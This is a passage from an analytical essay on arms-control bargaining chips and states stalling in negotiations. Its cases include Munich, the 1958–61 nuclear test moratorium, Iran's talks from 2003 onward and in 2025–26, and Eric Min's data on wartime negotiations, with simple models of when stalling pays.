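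These supporters can be added to the earlier example. The programme takes 0.10 from B. Suppose that finishing it would cost A another 0.04, and that its supporters at home would make its cancellation worth 0.05 less to A's leaders. They would then want at least 0.11 to cancel it, which is more than B would pay. In general, if *g* is what the programme would gain A at B's expense, *c* the remaining cost and *s* the value of pleasing its supporters, a trade requires

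*s* < *c* < *g* + *s*.

If *c* is too high, B knows that A will drop the programme anyway and offers nothing. If *c* is below *s*, A will not give up the programme for any concession B would make. As the work goes on, *c* falls and *s* usually rises, so A can no longer use the programme as a bargaining chip if it waits too long.

Safeguard was near the upper limit, since Congress might have cancelled it without getting anything in return, and MIRVs had probably passed the lower limit. Hayes found the same pattern in the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the United States gave up a huge shipbuilding programme, but Congress had been unlikely to pay for much of it.

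Hayes thought that bargaining chips also lead to more bargaining chips. If both sides insist on ending up equal, neither can trade a useful weapon for the other's spare one, so each prepares spare weapons of its own. Even an agreement can lead to more chips. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* asks Congress both to approve the 1972 agreements quickly and to strongly support a new missile submarine and a new bomber. One argument for these weapons was that they would strengthen the American position in the next round of talks.

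In December 1982, a former participant in such negotiations wrote in *The bargaining chip theory*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, that supporters had called almost every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip at some point. All of them had gone into service in quantity except missile defence, which Congress had fiercely opposed. The writer opposed funding the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that the Reagan administration was defending as a chip. Congress paid for 50 of them, and some stayed in service until 2005.

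The 1987 treaty, signed five years after the article appeared, was a large exception. The Pershings and ground-launched cruise missiles were already deployed and popular with many NATO commanders, yet the United States destroyed them all. It probably helped that Reagan had stated his terms publicly in 1981, which made it awkward to ask for more when Moscow finally accepted them. Some people tried anyway. In 1987 Nixon and Kissinger publicly criticised the emerging deal, and General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, argued that Western Europe needed the missiles even if the SS-20s were removed.

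## When have states been accused of using talks to gain time?

Governments often accuse rivals of stalling but can seldom prove it. Russia's delays in 1903 are a rare clear case, since historians know that the tsar's viceroy recommended them. Three better-known cases are harder to judge: Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany, the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In each, the judgment depends on who was building, what they hid, how much time they gained, what the other side did meanwhile, and what would probably have happened without talks.

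### Britain and Germany before the war

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany a small surface fleet and no submarines. In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build up to 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage, with a higher limit for submarines. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days later, so it must have begun work while Versailles still forbade it. Germany also lied about the size of its ships. It told Britain that the battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, but the finished ship displaced nearly 42,000.

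The agreement probably had little effect on German shipbuilding. The yards were short of steel and skilled workers, and the surface fleet was still well under 35 per cent of Britain's when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. His main gain was political, because Britain had accepted German naval rearmament without consulting France, only two months after joining France and Italy in condemning Germany for rearming.

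At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain was playing for time, although many people have since regarded Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, as a dupe. In their account, British leaders already believed in 1936 that Germany had become stronger. They hoped concessions would delay a war until rearmament had restored the balance, which they thought would happen by the end of the decade. They did not expect concessions to prevent a war in the end.

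Some of the military advice fits this account. Ten days before the Munich agreement, Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the government's main defence committee, wrote that if war had to come, Britain would do better to wait six to twelve months before fighting. He was thinking mainly of air defence.

Chamberlain's conduct fits less well with the idea that Britain was buying time. A month after Munich, he told the Cabinet that people were wrong to think the agreement called for more rearmament. He also resisted conscription and a ministry to organise war production until the spring of 1939. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) challenged Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published them. *When states appease* (2014) argues that Chamberlain had strong electoral and party reasons to spend money at home and saw appeasement as a way to do so while reducing the danger from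 Germany.

Chamberlain may also have wanted a stronger air force to deter Hitler from attacking. In that case he was hedging, and sincerely wanted the talks to succeed. Probably his military advisers wanted time, he hoped for peace, and the same policy served both aims.

Without the Munich agreement, war would probably have begun in October 1938. Hitler had told his army to be ready to invade Czechoslovakia by the first of that month, and France was bound by treaty to defend it. The agreement delayed the war by eleven months, and both sides kept rearming during that time.

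| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| British squadrons with modern fighters | About 5 | About 26 |
| British coastal radar stations | 5 | About 20 |
| Aircraft built during the year, Britain | About 2,800 | About 7,900 |
| Aircraft built during the year, Germany | About 5,200 | About 8,300 |
| Czechoslovakia | More than 30 divisions facing Germany | Occupied, with its weapons and arms factories in German hands |
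| Soviet Union | Committed to help Czechoslovakia if France did | Committed by treaty not to fight Germany |

Britain gained more in the air and Germany more on land. Three of the ten German armoured divisions that invaded France in 1940 relied on Czech tanks. If war had begun in 1938, those tanks would have been on the other side, and Germany's western fortifications would have been unfinished.

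British planners cared most about air power because they feared a sudden, devastating bombing campaign, a danger they overrated. General Hellmuth Felmy, whom the German air force had told to plan for war with Britain, reported in September 1938 that he lacked the means for a decisive attack. His bombers would have had to fly from Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts. They could attack Britain on a large scale in 1940 because Germany had conquered France and the Low Countries, and its gains after Munich had made that easier. Britain's new fighters were therefore vital in 1940 partly because Germany had also used the year after Munich to strengthen its position.

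Britain also became more united. Canada, Australia and South Africa had been reluctant to fight for Czechoslovakia, but after Hitler broke the Munich agreement by occupying Prague, all three joined the war within about a week of its outbreak. Militarily, however, Germany probably gained more from the delay. This suggests that a government can stall deliberately, get the time it wanted and still end up in a weaker position than its rival. It does not refute Ripsman and Levy, whose argument is about what British leaders expected.

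### The nuclear test moratorium

No treaty obliged the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to keep up the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, and they had no inspectors at each other's test sites. The main dispute at the Geneva test-ban conference was how to detect underground explosions. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data showed small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts from both sides had agreed the previous summer. Soviet diplomats suspected that this was an excuse for delay.

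The two sides came fairly close in March 1960. Moscow accepted the idea of a treaty that left out small underground tests, provided everyone also voluntarily stopped those tests for a time. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, a summit in Paris collapsed, and the talks lost momentum. A year later Moscow was demanding that a three-member council, with a Soviet member who could veto its decisions, run the inspections.

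In July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to resume nuclear testing, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person there who openly objected. Diplomats in Geneva kept negotiating. At the end of August, after Khrushchev had spent months promising not to be the first to test, Moscow radio announced the decision. The first bomb went off 49 hours later, Time's *Russia* reported in September.

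It is less clear when he made up his mind. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months. It had carried out more than 50 tests by early November 1961, and a series that large takes long preparation. But a government can get ready to test before it has decided to. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, American intelligence analysts dated Moscow's loss of interest in a treaty to early spring 1961. They thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing soon and take the blame.

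If the analysts were right, Soviet diplomats stalled for about the last five months of a negotiation that had lasted almost three years, and the earlier talks may well have been sincere. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* records a different explanation from Khrushchev, who said in September 1961 that Western threats of war over Germany had forced him to act. The Berlin Wall had gone up the month before, so the crisis was real, but it cannot explain preparations that began much earlier.

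The Americans also worked in secret, carrying out about three dozen hidden experiments at the Los Alamos laboratory from January 1960 to August 1961 to check that warheads would not explode by accident. Each released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and together they gave the United States far less information than a full test would have. The intelligence analysts treated secret Soviet testing during the pause as only a possibility.

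Overall, the pause preserved an American lead, since the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests by the time it began and the Soviet Union fewer than 100. Moscow gained its advantage by choosing when to end the pause. The Americans could test underground within two weeks, but needed until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere, where they could try out large weapons and study their effects. The Soviet Union therefore had a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing.

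Burr and Montford (2003) find that officials on both sides of the Cold War had been pressing for more tests. Some in Washington wanted to develop small battlefield weapons. The British government faced much less pressure. Moore used archival records in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* and found that the government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Britain nevertheless let the Americans use Christmas Island in the Pacific in exchange for access to the American underground site in Nevada.

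Kennedy concluded that a ban on testing was not enough if one side could secretly prepare to break it. In early 1962, Time reported that he would demand an inspection system to detect test preparations as well as tests. He also argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists working for years on experiments that might never take place. The Soviet government could order its scientists to stay ready, so it lost less by waiting.

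In summer 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks of final talks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside a rival's territory. The treaty avoided the inspection problem that had blocked a complete ban by leaving underground tests legal, and hundreds of them followed.

Without the Geneva talks, both sides would probably have gone on testing at about the rate of 1958, when they held more than 100 tests between them. They made up for some of the lost tests in 1962, the busiest year of testing on record, but the pause probably still reduced the total. It left the Americans at a disadvantage for a few months rather than three years.

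### Iran and the Europeans, 2003–05

Iran's plant at Isfahan converts processed uranium ore into a gas, and centrifuges at Natanz spin the gas to enrich it, which raises the share of the isotope that splits most easily. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 3.5 per cent, which most nuclear power stations need, or to about 90 per cent, which bombs need. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran had been building nuclear facilities in secret, and the following year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, demanded a full account.

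In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, disclose its past activities and accept tougher inspections. The Europeans promised to resist American pressure to send the case to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions.

Hassan Rouhani, who led the Iranian side and later became president, described these talks in a speech to senior officials, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, which an Iranian journal published in September 2005. Critics have ever since quoted a passage in which he said that technicians were installing equipment at Isfahan while diplomats talked in Tehran. He added that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Esfahan", as translated in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. The Washington Times (2006) translated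 "calm environment" as "tame situation" and presented the speech as an account of Iran's policy of deception.

The date and the audience affect how much the passage proves. The Iran Primer puts the speech in mid-2005, but *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane 2006) dates it to autumn 2004, during Ramadan. Kane's date is more convincing, because Rouhani ended by telling his listeners it was time to break their fast, and the text was in print before the next Ramadan. He was therefore speaking shortly before Iran signed the Paris Agreement of November 2004, which extended the suspension to Isfahan. Some of his listeners thought talking to Europe was a mistake, so he had good reason to assure them the nuclear programme had not suffered.

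Rouhani's account of Iran's aims is consistent with stalling. Iranian leaders expected the case to reach the Security Council whatever they did, and wanted to put that off because the United States was at its most confident after conquering Iraq. He said that even fruitless talks would delay the referral by a year and give Iran time to work on the technology. If Iran mastered the whole fuel cycle, the world would have to accept it, as it had accepted Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment.

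But he also called a political agreement "very desirable" and thought that both sides might settle for less than they wanted. He said that Iran and the Europeans each suspected the other of trying to dupe them. Kane thinks the speech supports the view that Iran negotiated mainly to gain time. The speech shows that Iran expected to gain from the talks even if they failed, but Iran could still have preferred a deal.

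Even Rouhani's most damaging remark, that Iran suspended only work that was free of technical problems, is open to dispute. Kane treats it as an admission, but RFE/RL's *Iran*, a 2006 summary of the speech, presents it as Rouhani's description of what the Europeans had come to believe.

The work at Isfahan was not much of a secret. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in 2000, and by Rouhani's account the start of activity there was one reason the Europeans failed to get Iran's case closed in June 2004. Iran did hide its designs for an advanced centrifuge, leaving them out of its supposedly complete declaration of October 2003. They came to light when Libya disclosed what it had bought from the dealer who had supplied Iran.

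The talks delayed the referral to the Security Council by more than two years, until February 2006. In that time Iran finished the Isfahan plant and, by Rouhani's count in 2004, raised the number of its working centrifuges from about 150 to 500. When an interviewer suggested during his 2013 presidential campaign that he had halted the programme, Rouhani said he had left about 1,700 centrifuges ready, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Can Rouhani Deliver a Nuclear Deal?*

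The Europeans gained something too. Iran did not enrich uranium at Natanz while the suspension lasted, and inspectors saw more of its programme than before. The Paris Agreement also left the new Isfahan plant mostly idle until August 2005. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had stopped trying to design a weapon in the autumn of 2003. Suspending enrichment held Iran's programme back less before Isfahan could supply the centrifuges with gas than it did once the plant was ready.

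Without talks, the case would probably have gone to the Security Council in November 2003. Iran would still have finished Isfahan and might well have started enriching sooner. Rouhani claimed that Iran would have announced its suspension even without a European promise. If so, the talks changed less than either side thought, though the claim also helped him deny that he had conceded anything.

Participants and observers explained the outcome differently. An Iranian nuclear official, Mohammad-Reza Sa'idi, said in an interview translated by MEMRI in 2005 that the European offer did not adequately deal with either Isfahan or Natanz. American officials had told the Europeans from the start that Iran was lying. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli think tank, says Rouhani exploited the talks to finish the plant. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, quoted the Isfahan remark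 at the UN in 2013, weeks before Rouhani's government accepted an interim nuclear deal. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary during the talks, said, also in 2013, that the talks could have settled the dispute in 2005 if the Bush administration had not stood in the way.

### Did later talks cover preparations for an attack?

A 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the limits. In April 2025 Iran and the United States began indirect talks, mediated by Oman, and Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, grew from about 275 kilograms in February to more than 400 in May. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran was adding roughly one bomb's worth a month.

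On 12 June the front page of Iran Daily (2025) quoted Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying a deal was "within reach" if the Americans lifted sanctions and allowed enrichment. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran accused the Americans of using diplomacy as cover. Talks could help the attackers, because a target that expects another meeting is less likely to disperse its commanders and weapons. Unnamed Israeli officials told reporters on the day of the attack that Trump had only pretended to oppose it, so that the Iranians would not take precautions. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war. European ministers then met Araghchi in Geneva, and Trump struck on 22 June.

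Other evidence suggests that the talks were more than a trick. Trump had set a deadline of 60 days, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first. Two days before the attack, the United States publicly ordered some of its diplomats to leave Iraq. Netanyahu said that in November 2024, months before the talks began, he had told the armed forces to prepare, and that he had first planned to strike in April 2025. That spring, American officials told reporters that Trump had declined to support an early Israeli strike because he wanted to negotiate. So without the talks, the attack might have come sooner.

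The talks may have helped Israel even if the United States was negotiating sincerely. Israel was not part of the talks, so it did not have to deceive the negotiators. It only needed Iran to think that the United States would restrain Israel until the next round.

Netanyahu publicly justified the attack by saying that Iran was close to a bomb and that waiting would be too dangerous. Iran denied seeking one. The European governments wanted a settlement but distrusted Iran. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of them, while Britain, France and Germany urged Iran to keep negotiating. Ricci (2026) reports in *What does Iran want from talks with the US?* that the three countries had the UN restore its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, and that Iran then stopped cooperating with the inspectors.

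Diplomacy and military preparations again went on together in February 2026, this time openly. Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative* reported that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. On 26 February the two sides met in Geneva while American ships and aircraft gathered in the region. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reported that the Omani mediator described significant progress and announced technical talks in Vienna the following week. But Iranian state television reported that Iran would keep enriching uranium and would not send any abroad. The United States and Israel attacked Iran within two days.

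Iran's contradictory statements make it hard to tell what it was offering, and American mistakes may have made the offer look worse. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*, based on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings to reporters, argues that he misunderstood the nuclear programme and misdescribed Iran's positions. These errors probably encouraged Trump to think that Iran was not serious. The association also doubts that anything short of complete surrender to American demands would have prevented the strikes. If the association is right, it was the American side that did not want the available deal, though American officials could say the same of Iran.

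In June 2026 a memorandum extended a ceasefire by at least 60 days, and high-level US-Iran talks followed in Switzerland. According to The News International's *US-Iran talks show 'encouraging progress' despite Trump's tough rhetoric* (2026), mediators from Qatar and Pakistan saw "encouraging progress". A senior Middle Eastern official later said Iran had been close to a compromise on its nuclear programme in its talks with Vice President JD Vance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*. But the talks produced no final agreement, and another round through Qatar in early November ended without a breakthrough.

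The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 November Trump said he did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. Later that month, in remarks carried by Sky News Arabia, Trump said victory would come whenever he wanted it and that he was giving Iran every chance to make a deal. The United States was still blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed. Iran offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States lifted the blockade and sanctions, according to Yeni Safak's *Araghchi*, but Araghchi had seen no need for a meeting at that stage.

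By December 2026, each government was publicly acting as though it had time to wait, and at least one of them was probably wrong. Iran also had a reason other than stalling to avoid talks. Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman had again accused the Americans of attacking during negotiations. After two such attacks, Iran could no longer assume that scheduling another meeting would protect it from attack until then.

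Outsiders could not tell whether Iran was rebuilding. It had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the war of June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believed Iran was storing enriched uranium. Trump said the United States had seen no real activity at another site, which he threatened to bomb if he attacked Iran again.

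### What hindsight hides

These cases became famous because each was followed by a world war, a surprise series of tests or an attack. A successful stall may go unnoticed, because the builder gets stronger and signs on better terms, and everyone remembers a long negotiation that ended well. Sincere talks, on the other hand, look very much like a stall if they fail while one side is building.

Suppose that 100 governments negotiate while building up their arms. Eighty want a deal, but half of them fail to get one for ordinary reasons. The other 20 are stalling. Fifteen of these drag out the talks until they collapse, and five grow strong enough to sign the agreement they wanted. A historian who took every failed negotiation for a stall would accuse 55 governments, be wrong about 40 of them, and miss the five that stalled most successfully.

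Later testimony can make this worse, because people would rather look shrewd than gullible. Rouhani told a domestic audience that he had outmanoeuvred the Europeans at a time when his rivals were accusing him of giving in to them. Some of Chamberlain's colleagues claimed after the war that Munich had bought Britain a valuable year. Both claims contain some truth, but they also made a disappointing negotiation look clever. Ismay's note and Chamberlain's remarks to the Cabinet are better evidence, because they date from before anyone knew the outcome. Even such records can conflict, as they do here, when the people running a policy want different things from it.

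One famous case can also affect how governments interpret later ones. Jeffrey Record, in a study for the US Army, wrote that no historical event had influenced American decisions to use force after 1945 more than the appeasement of Hitler. A president who expects another Munich will be quick to suspect that a slow negotiation is a trick. If he attacks, he may destroy the evidence that would have shown whether he was right. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to see it on the day Israel attacked. Seventeen months later, the agency was still asking for the facility's design.

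## What do records of wartime negotiations show about stalling?

Famous cases cannot show how common stalling is. For *Words of War*, Eric Min tried to record every negotiation between warring governments from 1823 to 2003. He used more than 350 sources, including diplomatic papers, histories and newspapers, to identify the days on which the two sides were negotiating in 92 wars. A day counted if official representatives were exchanging or considering offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator.

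The 189 rounds of talks in his data took up 17 per cent of all days of war. He may have missed some recent secret talks, because governments can keep them classified for decades, and the latest in his data date from 1965.

He also recorded who won each of 1,708 battles, usually judging by which side ended up holding the contested place. He measured how clearly the fighting favoured one side by that side's lead in battles won over the previous sixty days. This measure is crude. A clash over one fort counts as much as a battle for a capital, nearly half the battles come from the two world wars, and only fifty come from the whole Vietnam War.

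### Who wanted the talks?

Min could not directly observe whether negotiators over two centuries were sincere, so he recorded who had initiated each round of talks. He expected talks to be sincere more often when the warring sides had sought them than when outsiders had pressed for them. President Theodore Roosevelt arranged the 1905 peace conference between Russia and Japan, but Min classifies it as initiated by the belligerents because Japan had quietly asked him to arrange it.

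The belligerents had sought 113 of the rounds, and 34 per cent of these ended the war, compared with 14 per cent of the other 76. Min also estimated how talks changed the chance that a war would end the next day, after accounting for other features of the war. Talks that the belligerents had sought multiplied that chance by 11.8, and talks that came from outside pressure multiplied it by 2.8. The difference between the two is statistically significant.

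Most talks held under outside pressure took place early in a war, when honest negotiators may still disagree about who will win. Some of these talks also succeeded. In 1906, the United States and Mexico pressed Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras into talks that ended their war within a day.

Mediators might also choose the most hopeless conflicts, which would make mediation look less effective than it is. Min checked this against a separate list of 151 diplomatic interventions in wars after 1945. Outsiders were no more likely to step in when the issues were graver or when more states were fighting. They intervened far more often in wars that involved no major power, perhaps because small states find it harder to refuse mediation.

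### Why pressure can fill the table with people who don't want a deal

Min's explanation starts from governments' fear that asking for talks will make them look weak. In December 1877, after Russia had captured 43,000 Ottoman troops at Plevna, the Ottoman government sent other states a note saying that the time had come for peace. Min recounts that it sent another note five days later to explain that it was not asking as a defeated power. A government with this fear will seldom ask for talks unless it is clearly losing, and by then it usually wants a settlement.

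Outside pressure removes much of this risk, because a government can present its attendance as respect for the United Nations or for an ally. It also gives the government more to lose by refusing. A government that does not want to settle may then attend anyway, to shift the blame for the war or to gain time to regroup. Stalling is less tempting after a string of defeats, when more time is likely to bring more losses.

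To test this, Min compared wars up to 1945 with later ones, because the United Nations and other post-war institutions made it easier to press governments to talk. A statistical search for sudden changes in how often warring sides negotiated also found breaks in 1945 and 1972.

| | Wars up to 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Rounds that came from outside pressure | 27 of 116 | 49 of 73 |
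| Change in the rate at which talks start, for each extra battle in one side's lead | +15% (7 to 24) | +9% (−12 to 35) |
| Change in the rate at which talks end the war, for each extra battle in one side's lead | +27% (11 to 45) | +122% (18 to 316) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. Talks clearly became more frequent after 1945, and outsiders brought about many more of them. In both periods, talks were more likely to succeed when one side was plainly winning, although the estimate for the later period is very imprecise.

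Min also concludes that after 1945 the fighting no longer influenced when talks began, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two estimates, 15 and 9 per cent, are close, and the later interval contains the earlier one. The link may have weakened, or there may be too few wars since 1945 to detect it.

Obstinate negotiators are not necessarily stalling. In *Painful Words*, Min (2022) compared the transcripts of all the Korean War negotiations with daily military reports. He argues that negotiators become obstinate when the fighting is fierce but inconclusive, because they want to show resolve.

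### Does anyone gain from the pause?

An army needs a lull in the fighting to regroup. Min found 30 per cent fewer battles on days with talks than he would otherwise have expected. The reduction was 43 per cent for talks that the belligerents had sought, but only 6 per cent for talks held under outside pressure, which could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with his theory, because the talks he thinks most likely to be insincere gave the armies hardly any rest. Perhaps governments gained mostly political benefits from them.

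Min then compared the sixty days before each failed round with the sixty days after it. The fighting became more one-sided afterwards, by a little over a fifth of a battle on average, and tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked at the start of the war. He calls the change sizeable, though it is less than a third of a standard deviation for a typical war. It was largest after the first failed round. Min's explanation is that the attacker had chosen when to start the war and was ready, while its target still had to mobilise.

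The shift disappeared when he repeated the analysis with imaginary rounds of talks placed at random, so the passage of time alone does not explain it. But real talks do not start at random. If they tend to start just after the attacker's early successes, the target might have recovered soon afterwards even without talks. The shift also does not show that anyone planned it, because a government negotiating honestly would also have kept calling up troops.

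### Crete in 1897 and Cyprus in 1974

*Words of War* compares two wars that Greece and Turkey fought over islands. In April 1897 the Ottoman Empire declared war on Greece, which had sent troops to seize Crete. Within ten days the Greek army was retreating and the prime minister had resigned. The new government wanted peace but did not dare to ask for it, so on 3 May its foreign minister privately told the European powers that Greece would like them to take the initiative.

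The fear of looking weak prolonged a war that Greece already wanted to stop. The powers were still arguing about conditions, and Germany insisted that Greece first give up Crete. By the time the other five made an offer on 6 May, Greece had lost two more towns. Greece accepted on 8 May, but the Ottomans agreed only after winning again at Domokos on 17 May. Armistice talks on 20 May ended the fighting that day.

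In July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later, and the UN Security Council called for negotiations the same day. A ceasefire on 22 July left Turkish troops holding a narrow corridor from the north coast to Nicosia, the capital. The foreign ministers of Turkey, Greece and Britain met in Geneva while Turkey landed more troops and tanks.

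By the time a second conference opened in August, the new Cypriot president had resigned and the government in Athens had fallen, so Turkey's original grievance was gone. Turkey now demanded self-government for Turkish Cypriots over about a third of the island. Glafcos Clerides, the acting president, asked for up to 48 hours to consult. Turkey refused and attacked within hours, on 14 August. Two days later it held more than a third of Cyprus.

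Staying away from Geneva would have hurt Turkey diplomatically, and its army was much stronger by the end of the talks than at the beginning. But Turkey had asked for about as much land as it then took, so it may have been using the reinforcements as leverage and might have signed if the Greek Cypriots had given way. The pause also helped the attacker here, whereas in Min's data pauses more often helped the side under attack.

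### Reasons to refuse

Oriana Skylar Mastro and David Siegel built a formal model of wartime governments' fear that being willing to talk will make them look weak. *Decoding Diplomacy*, a summary from APARC, the Stanford research centre where Mastro works, describes two situations in which a government at war will open itself to talks. Either its enemy already thinks it would lose more than it gained by escalating, or the government has just shown resilience that a weaker side could not have shown. Otherwise, willingness to talk may encourage the enemy to hit harder.

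Mastro and Siegel's main case is North Vietnam, which ignored or rejected more than 2,000 American attempts to open talks in the first three years of the war. According to *Words of War*, a North Vietnamese ambassador told a Norwegian colleague that when Hanoi had shown interest in talks earlier, the Americans had taken it as weakness and escalated. The Tet Offensive of early 1968 failed militarily, but it convinced Washington that North Vietnam could keep fighting. By Mastro and Siegel's account, Hanoi could then agree to talks without looking weak, and it did so in April.

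The timing has another explanation. Hanoi had long demanded an end to the bombing, and President Johnson had just stopped it over most of North Vietnam. Hanoi had also been somewhat open to talks before Tet, since the secret contacts of 1965 in Min's data were between one of its representatives and a former American ambassador. So although the case is good evidence that governments fear looking weak, it is weaker evidence that Tet removed that fear.

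APARC reports that Mastro and Siegel want outside mediators to offer guarantees that make talking less risky. If Min is right, these guarantees would help governments that want peace, but would also partly help those that are stalling.

Margaret Thatcher had a different reason for refusing talks during the Falklands War. *Words of War* quotes her telling a BBC interviewer that Argentina could keep negotiations going on and on, and that meanwhile "it will get more and more difficult for us to use a military option". Delay had favoured Britain while its ships were on their way, but once they arrived they could not wait at sea through the southern winter, so within a few weeks delay had begun to favour Argentina.

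Ukraine refused Russia's call for talks in October 2022 because it expected Russia to use them to conscript soldiers and restock. Min writes that Russian sources later confirmed this. A government that would accept a fair settlement may therefore still refuse to talk because it expects a pause to leave it worse off.

### Fighting on to keep what one holds

"Stalling" has another meaning in *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020), which models why a side would fight a war that it expects to lose. In the model, the side fights because it enjoys what it holds until the war ends. Neither side's strength changes, and nobody uses talks to gain time.

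Suppose rebels hold 80 per cent of a province during a war but have only a 10 per cent chance of winning all of it when the war ends. The province is worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.10 while it lasts. The rebels are impatient and give the war years a weight of 0.7 and everything afterwards 0.3. The government's weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.52 to the rebels and 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.74 to the government. These add up to 1.26, more than the province is worth, so no lasting division of it will satisfy both sides.

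In general, war follows when

(*G* − *R*)(*p* − *q*) > (1 − *G*)*c* + (1 − *R*)*c*,

where *G* and *R* are the weights that the government and the rebels give to the period after the war, *p* is the government's chance of winning, *q* its share during the war and *c* the cost of fighting. If the two are equally patient, the left side is zero and they settle. They also settle if the war would end at once or never end, because then they weight the two periods alike.

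The government and the rebels would both prefer a deal that let the rebels keep their 80 per cent for as long as the war would have lasted and then hand most of it over. But the government will not agree, because the rebels would fight when the time came to hand it over. The paper's example is the Tamil Tigers, who ran their own courts and bank in part of Sri Lanka during a war that they lost after about 25 years. An agreed freeze on new weapons would not have removed their reason to fight, since they were not waiting to become stronger.

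### How much applies to rivals at peace?

Rivals in an arms race have no battles to show them who is ahead. Weapons tests and published budgets give some idea, but a government can believe for years that its programme is about to overtake its rival's. Min's theory predicts that stalling is most common where information is poor and outsiders are pressing for talks. Many arms races meet both conditions, but his data contain no peacetime talks, so they cannot test the prediction there.

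Stalling may also be easier in peacetime. A state that is building weapons doesn't need a pause in fighting, because its factories can work at full speed while diplomats meet. Asking for talks probably looks less like surrender when nobody is losing a war, although leaders can still fear looking weak. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed that an offer to negotiate might look weak to the Soviets.

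The timescales also differ greatly. Half of the rounds in Min's data lasted nine days or less, while the first strategic arms talks took two and a half years. An effect on battles over the next sixty days gives little idea of what years of delay would do to a weapons programme. Every dispute in the data had also already led to war, so the data cannot show how often stalling provokes an attack in peacetime.

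## How can a negotiator limit what a rival gains from delay?

A rival benefits from stalling when it gains more by building during the talks than it expects to lose by being caught. Suppose it gains 2 points for each month of building and can prolong the talks for six months. The other side has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, in which case the rival would lose 10 points through sanctions or forgone concessions but keep what it had built. The rival gains 12 points against an expected loss of 3, so it stalls.

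If the two sides agree on a freeze that stops 80 per cent of the building, the gain drops to 2.4 points and the rival does better to settle. In general, stalling no longer pays when

*g* × *m* × (1 − *f*) < *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the gain per month, *m* the number of months, *f* the share of the building that the freeze stops, *p* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows.

Small changes could make stalling worthwhile again. If the chance of getting caught were 20 per cent instead of 30, the expected loss would fall to 2, less than the gain. Two more months of talks would raise the gain to 3.2, which would also be enough if the chance of detection stayed at 30 per cent. If the risk of detection kept building up at the same monthly rate, the rival would have to stretch the talks past 14 months to come out ahead.

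### Freezing the programme during the talks

A freeze has drawbacks for the side that asks for it. The builder will usually want something in return, and once it has that, it may be content with the freeze and never sign anything further. A freeze may also stop useful civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones.

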